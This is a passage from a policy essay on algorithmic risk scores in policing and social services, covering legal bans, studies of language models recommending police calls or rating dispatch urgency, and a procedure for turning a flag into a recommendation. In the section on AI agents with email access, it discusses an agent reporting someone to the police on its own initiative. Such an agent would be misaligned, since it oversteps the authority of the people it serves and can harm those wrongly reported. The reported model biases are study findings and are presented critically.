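The Commission's examples do not include a combined score, like the one that gave Tom and Ray each a 10% chance of being involved in a shooting as either victim or shooter. On a natural reading of the ban, adding victims to the label doesn't exempt a score, because the system still predicts offending.

The exception might then apply to Ray but not to Tom. Police could argue that Ray's gun arrests are verifiable facts linked to crime, though old arrests are weak evidence that he is involved in anything now. They could not make the same argument about Tom, who has no arrests. A force could therefore score Ray lawfully but have to leave out Tom, who is much more likely to need protection.

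The simplest remedy is to replace the single score with separate victim and offender models. The force could run the victim model on both men under the high-risk rules and use the offender model only where the exception clearly applies.

Splitting the score doesn't settle what happens when someone misuses the half that predicts victims. Chicago police said they had looked for suspects on a list of likely victims. If a detective in Europe did the same, a lawyer for someone on the list could point out that the ban covers using a system as well as selling it, and argue that the detective used this one to predict offending. A lawyer for the police could reply that the software predicted only who would be shot, and that the detective drew his own conclusion. The wording of the ban doesn't clearly resolve this, and without a log of who opened the list and why, the dispute might never reach a court.

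### Amnesty's call for a ban

In *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026), Amnesty International called on states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security, even when a human makes the final decision. It defines risk profiling as assessing how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. That definition covers the combined score for Tom and Ray but not a model that predicts only who will be shot.

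Amnesty objects that agencies train their models on substitutes for crime and benefit fraud, such as rearrest, which carry past discrimination into the scores. It found little evidence that acting on the predictions reduces offending. It also considers human review too weak a safeguard, because the system has already singled the person out as a suspect before an official looks at the case. Authorities could instead investigate people on concrete evidence about them as individuals, or check a random sample.

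Much of this fits what happened in Chicago, where the police list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot. But Amnesty goes too far in calling these systems fundamentally inaccurate. The 150 people whom the Los Angeles model scored highest had new cases or bookings at about 16 times the average rate, so its predictions were far better than chance. This doesn't answer the complaint about substitutes, since a new case or booking isn't the same as a crime.

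Random checks may work for benefit claims, but they would be a poor way to fill 150 places in a support programme. A ban could also make some decisions harsher. In the Utah trial, judges who saw a risk score imposed cash bail less often than judges who didn't.

Amnesty's report is inconsistent about whether its proposed ban would cover the Los Angeles programme. The glossary describes risk profiling as leading to extra enforcement, such as scrutiny, fines or arrest, which would exclude a score used only to prepare social services. But the proposed ban covers criminal justice authorities that assess anyone's risk of reoffending, as the City Attorney's office did. Limiting the ban to profiling that leads to extra enforcement would remove the ambiguity and still forbid Pasco's prolific offender list.

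Amnesty would have good reason to resist that change. Police in Chicago, London and Pasco all described their lists as at least partly protective, and people on all three lists faced police attention they could not refuse.

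## How an AI system that recommends actions should treat an ambiguous flag

Police once arrested Daniel and a friend together. Someone has now shot the friend, and Daniel's estimated chance of being shot in the next year has risen from 9% to 17%. Until now, the city's software showed a score, and an outreach worker or a police commander decided how to respond. Suppose the city adds a language model that reads the score and Daniel's file and recommends an action, such as "Offer a job placement" or "Request a police visit".

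Somebody still chooses between helping Daniel and watching him, but it is harder to see who. It may be the person who wrote the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every case. If the prompt lists only a police visit, surveillance and no action as options, the model is unlikely to recommend a job. It may also be whoever set the software's default. If neither the prompt nor the default settles the choice, it depends on how a company that knows nothing about Daniel trained the model.

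*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same risk estimates can lead to opposite recommendations, depending on which model an agency uses. The study gave eight language models ten pairs of homeless households and asked which household in each pair should get scarce long-term housing, leaving the other with emergency shelter. The prompt did not say whether need or likely success should count for more. When the models saw only estimates of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, seven favoured the lower-risk household and GPT-3.5 nearly always favoured the higher-risk one. An agency that changed models could therefore reverse its policy by accident, even though American homelessness services are supposed to consider vulnerability when they set priorities.

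Officials may not notice, because people tend to go along with such choices. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a randomised study by Anthropic in which expert analysts worked with AI agents. The analysts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices such as which outcome to measure, although the researchers had assigned the preferences at random.

Immigration officers in the United States already act on software's suggestions about where to go. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes ELITE, a tool that maps possible targets for deportation and gives each address a confidence score. A deportation officer testified that an ELITE lead had prompted a raid and that he did not know what data it was based on, so he could have told a judge little about why officers had picked that area.

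### Whether to call the police

An early test, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), used 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring cameras had shared online. Each video showed one person near a home, and human annotators saw a theft or break-in in 39% of them. The researchers showed frames from the videos to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called.

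The models rarely labelled a video as showing a crime, and Gemini never did. But for videos that showed no crime, Gemini recommended calling the police 38.5% of the time and Claude 43%. Claude's rate was only slightly higher for videos that did show one. GPT-4's rate was 12%, excluding refusals, which made up four-fifths of its responses. Although the models weren't given the cameras' locations, GPT-4 and Gemini were also less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, after adjustment for what the person was doing and other factors.

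These models are long out of date, and they were prompted for a yes-or-no answer, not for suggestions such as asking the stranger what he wanted.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a wider choice. Eleven models read invented emergency calls and assigned each call one of five priority levels, from a report taken by phone to an immediate specialist response. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 15 scenarios, changing one detail. In some scenarios, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in only one version. In others, the detail was Islamic dress, a Muslim name or whether someone was male or female. They ran every version in English and Mandarin Chinese.

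The detail shifted the priority by an average of only 0.015 of a level when a call described violence in progress, but by 0.207 in vaguer calls about someone loitering or following the caller home. All 34 cases in which a model's average rating moved by half a level or more came from the vague calls, although the prompt included an instruction to consider only the incident.

The shifts went in both directions. In English, nine of the eleven models treated an abandoned bag at a subway station as more urgent if the man who left it seemed to be Muslim, but Claude rated a man loitering near a monument 1.7 priority levels lower if he seemed to be Muslim. Describing the man who followed a caller home as Black also lowered the priority on average, so a frightened caller might wait longer for an officer. An ambiguous flag is much more like these vague calls than like a call about a stabbing in progress.

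### Advice in medicine, police procedure and social work

Models do better when the right advice is to seek help. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) tested six chatbots on messages that disclosed serious danger, including one from a pupil whose teacher wanted nude pictures. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini encouraged the user to seek help in every reply, and DeepSeek did so in 83% of its replies, while Llama and Grok 3 ranked last. This advice is supportive and does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary.

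Medical decisions that ration attention are harder. Guey and colleagues summarise studies of emergency departments in which a patient's race, gender or housing status changed models' severity ratings and treatment recommendations.

In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on 75 questions drawn from Korean police manuals. The models struggled, especially to give recommendations grounded in fact. Lee and colleagues warn that even an answer that is not legally wrong can lead an officer into an unlawful arrest. The models answered without seeing the manuals, so an agency that supplied its own rules would probably get better advice.

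Pokharel and colleagues also had two small models rank real households in St. Louis by vulnerability, using answers to confidential questionnaires. They ran each model twice on the same data. The correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means an identical order, and neither model's rankings came close to matching the official scores. Larger models may be much more consistent, but the researchers used small ones because they could not send the data to outside servers. Agencies with sensitive files may face the same restriction.

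### Asking a model to build the score

An agency may also ask a language model to write the code that produces its scores. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on three such tasks, including one based on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. For a child like Mia, the correct target was her baseline risk of another referral, which past investigations can hide.

The table shows how often the code aimed at the correct target. The newer group includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

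| What the prompt contained | Child welfare, older models | Child welfare, newer models | Health care, older models | Health care, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the data | 0% | 23% | 0% | 2% |
| Also a plain description of the decision and how it affects outcomes | 51% | 100% | 57% | 99% |
| Also the exact target, assumption and method | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For newer models, a short description of what the agency does with the score was nearly enough. Without it, 57% of their child welfare answers acknowledged the problem in the text but did not fix it in the code. Most of those answers warned that the code would not estimate risk without intervention, but a call screener who later saw Mia's score would not see the warning.

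Zhang and Coston used synthetic records for these two tasks and judged the code without running it. Correct code also depends on assumptions about the data, and the models often left these out of their answers. When the prompt simply specified which cases to train on, only 21% of the newer models' correct answers included any assumption.

### The summary on top of a safeguarding file

Software can influence a response without recommending one. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the UK's lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, which contain almost 110,000 names. Employers in some fields have a legal duty to refer staff to it. In October 2026 the government published a transparency record for an AI tool that summarises these referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length.

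According to the record, the tool reads the evidence in every referral submitted through the online portal, extracts the key information and cites the source document for each point. One AI model writes the text, another captions images and a third handles the search. Caseworkers see the summary when they first open a case for triage, the stage at which some cases stop. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month and, according to the record, still review the evidence and make every decision.

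Suppose a school refers Nadia, a hypothetical teaching assistant, because a boy had bruises after she restrained him. A witness statement on page 40 describes him hitting her with a chair. If the summary omits that page, Nadia looks like a danger to children, and readers won't know that she was in danger herself. If it omits an earlier complaint that she hurt another pupil, the case may wrongly stop at triage.

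DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, then on about 140 real cases. According to the record, caseworkers may rely too heavily on the summaries. It lists training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks as remedies. Automated checks also test whether the summary follows from the passages the tool retrieved. Illingworth points out that a summary could pass these checks and still miss a page, because they don't cover what the tool failed to retrieve.

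DBS has not published an accuracy figure. The nearest comparison is a Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked (22%) failed. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the Home Office does not tell claimants when it uses AI to summarise their cases. That tool uses a different model on different documents, so its failure rate can't be applied to DBS.

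Nadia has some protection against a wrongful bar. If DBS proposed to bar her, it would have to send her the information it was relying on and give her eight weeks to respond. Nobody has a similar chance to object when a case stops too early. DBS could look for such mistakes by having caseworkers triage a random sample of files without the summary and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who had it.

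UK guidance already covers some tools that can influence a decision without making it. Under the *Algorithmic transparency recording standard*, an agency that uses software to convert handwritten application forms into text may need to publish a record of the tool, because reading some people's handwriting poorly could affect who succeeds.

### When the model could contact the police itself

An AI agent with access to email could go further and report someone to the police. Two developers have published rules against their models doing this on their own initiative. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model should not take on the goal of enforcing laws or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be justified in principle. But it says Claude should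 rule this out for now unless it has authorisation, because its judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm.

An agent that acted on Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about the doorbell videos would have called the police for 43 of every 100 that showed no crime. Newer models may be far better, but Guey and colleagues' results suggest that vague situations are still the difficult ones.

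These rules cover what a model does unprompted. A company's staff can still make referrals, as OpenAI's reviewers do, and the rules don't specify what a model should recommend to an agency that asks. If Daniel's city authorises its software to alert the police about certain cases, the city's instructions determine which ones.

### Nine steps from flag to recommendation

The city could build the following procedure into its software. Nobody has tested the nine steps together, and the evidence for them is uneven.

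| Step | Rests on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the score predicts, for whom and over what period | Evidence | Newer models chose the right target once a prompt described the decision |
| 2. List every available response, including none | Judgment | A yes-or-no question about the police hides the alternatives |
| 3. Give the expected effect of each response, or write "unknown" | Evidence | The people at highest risk are not always those a response helps most |
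| 4. Set a higher cut-off for coercive responses | Both | The arithmetic is simple, but somebody has to judge the costs |
| 5. Require evidence of conduct beyond the score before recommending coercion | Judgment | A high score does not show that someone has done or threatened anything |
| 6. Ask for the person's consent to help | Judgment | Help that a person can't refuse is coercive |
| 7. Name the person who decides | Judgment | Somebody should have to explain the decision |
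| 8. Limit who receives the recommendation | Both | Wide sharing took Chicago's scores to prosecutors |
| 9. Record results separately for each response | Evidence | Nobody knows how most of Chicago's scores affected the people who had them |

A recommendation that begins "Daniel is high-risk" doesn't say which risk is high. It also hides the probability, as Colorado's 1-to-20 score did in practice.

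### Daniel at 17%

Daniel's 17% is his chance of being shot in the next year if the city does nothing new, not his chance of shooting anyone.

The city has six options. The table estimates Daniel's chance of being shot under each, using the Chicago results for jobs and police visits.

| Response | Type | Daniel's chance of being shot | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | 17% | The city's model |
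| A call from an outreach worker | Supportive | Unknown | None |
| A job with group therapy | Supportive | 10% or 15% | The READI trial: outreach referrals, or all participants |
| Help to move away for a while | Supportive | Unknown | None |
| Police visits | Coercive | 14%, but anywhere from 7% to 26% | The evaluation of Chicago's 2013 police list |
| Surveillance | Coercive | Unknown | None |

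Neither READI figure is statistically clear, so the true effect of the job could be very different from both. All these figures also apply to Daniel only if he would respond like the men in Chicago, and the periods studied there don't match his twelve months exactly.

This evidence doesn't show whether a job or a police visit would do more to reduce Daniel's chance of being shot. The argument for the job depends more on the 83 of every 100 people who would not have been shot even if the city did nothing. A job would give them a wage, while a police visit would bring them unwanted attention and possibly an arrest.

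The cut-off for the job depends on its price. At READI's $52,000 per participant, and with a prevented gunshot injury valued at $2.3 million, the job pays for itself if it lowers Daniel's risk by about 2.3 percentage points. A fall from 17% to 15% would not quite be enough, while a fall to 10% would be worth about three times the cost. A $50 phone call would break even if one call in 46,000 prevented a shooting, so the city should start with the call.

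The city can't tell whether Daniel meets its cut-off for surveillance. If the aim is to stop him from hurting someone, the cut-off applies to his chance of doing so, which nobody has estimated.

He also does not meet the requirement for evidence of conduct. The records behind the score already include his two past arrests, so citing them again would count them twice, and his friend's shooting was someone else's act. The county that Grimon and Mills studied has a similar limit. A child with a long history of child welfare involvement would probably get a high score, but the county should not investigate if the new allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect under state law. At the stage after triage, DBS similarly expects material such as witness statements and disciplinary minutes to help establish relevant conduct or a risk of harm.

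An outreach worker should therefore phone Daniel, explain that a score prompted the call and offer him the job. He may well not take it, since most of the men READI's algorithm picked never took part. If he refuses, the outreach team should not share that with anyone else, and it should not count against him later.

The recommendation must also name the person who decides, in this example Maria Lopez, who manages the outreach team. Naming her should not excuse everyone else. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises how technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to spot the risks. The city should therefore also record who wrote the prompt and which model produced the recommendation.

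Only Lopez's team should receive the flag. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) data policy lists its purposes for collecting personal data, such as issuing certificates and considering people for the barred lists. The city could similarly limit Daniel's record to one purpose, offering him help.

The finished recommendation might read:

> Daniel has an estimated 17% chance of being shot in the next twelve months. This is not an estimate of his chance of hurting anyone. We recommend phoning him this week, telling him that a score prompted the call, and offering him a place on the job programme. We also recommend asking whether he wants help to move away for a while, though we don't know how much that would reduce his risk. He can refuse either offer without penalty. Nothing in his file justifies a police visit or surveillance. The decision is Maria Lopez's, and this recommendation should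 stay within her team. We recommend recording, in six and twelve months, what the team offered, what he accepted, whether he has been shot or arrested, and whether he has been in work.

The city should collect the same results for people who got no offer. If it has more people like Daniel than job places, it could fill the places by lottery among those with similar scores and learn whether the programme works.

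### If Daniel is planning revenge

Daniel may think he knows who shot his friend and may be looking for the man. The procedure could miss this because it begins with a score about Daniel's own safety.

Specific threats therefore need a separate emergency route that does not depend on the score. If Daniel tells the outreach worker he is going to kill a named man tonight, she should get help at once rather than wait for nine steps. Software could apply the same exception to a message that names a target and a time. If Daniel only says "somebody will pay for this," the worker should ask him what he means before anyone treats it as a threat.

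Some people tell nobody, and some of the people with Chicago's highest victim scores were later arrested for shootings. A city that refuses to put everyone on such a list under surveillance may fail to prevent some of those shootings. It should admit this, and that it doesn't know how many shootings surveillance would stop.

### If staff ignore the recommendation, or obey it too readily

Caseworkers often disregard scores in the middle of the range, while the analysts in the Anthropic study mostly did what their agents preferred. A police commander might disregard Daniel's recommendation and send officers anyway. In a different case, he might follow a recommendation for a police visit without reading the paragraph about how uncertain its effect is.

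The software should therefore enforce the most important limits, not only state them in its output. For example, it could lock the surveillance option until somebody enters the evidence of conduct, then send that entry to a supervisor. An officer could still type in something worthless, but there would be a record with his name on it.

Evidence about the person also has to be able to overrule the software, because otherwise the person has no way to correct a mistake. Laperruque quotes a member of Congress, Bennie Thompson, as saying that American immigration officials told lawmakers an officer may ignore a birth certificate if a face-matching app indicates that the person is not a citizen.

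### If there is no help to offer

Many towns have no job programme, and the outreach team may be one person who is already fully booked. A police visit can then look like the natural choice because it is the only response available.

A police visit would still be a poor recommendation for Daniel. Estimates of the effect of police visits range from a large benefit to a large harm, and the lack of an alternative doesn't improve them. The software should report that no suitable response exists and count how often this happens. If a council learned that 60 people above the cut-off had received nothing, it could at least decide whether to pay for a programme.

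This leaves Daniel with a 17% chance of being shot and no help. The town should look for help elsewhere, such as from a hospital or a neighbouring city. If it finds none within a year, it should consider stopping production of the scores, because only the police would have a use for them.

### If the agency prefers to keep its options open

An agency can have a decent reason for leaving the response open, since an outreach worker may know things about Daniel that aren't in any file. The procedure lets Lopez choose any supportive response on the list, or none, as long as she records her choice.

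An agency can also have less respectable reasons for not specifying what a score is for. It can describe the score as protective when it asks for money and still use it to find suspects. Software won't prevent this, because the agency writes the prompt and can tell the model to prefer enforcement. An official who wants enforcement could also take surveillance off the list of coercive responses by calling it "monitoring support".

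Outsiders can catch this only if they can see the prompt, the list of responses and how many people received each one. Illingworth found the gap in DBS's checks by reading a record the government had published. But according to Illingworth, neither of the Home Office's two asylum tools appears on the same register, although officials use one of them to summarise the interviews on which people's claims depend.
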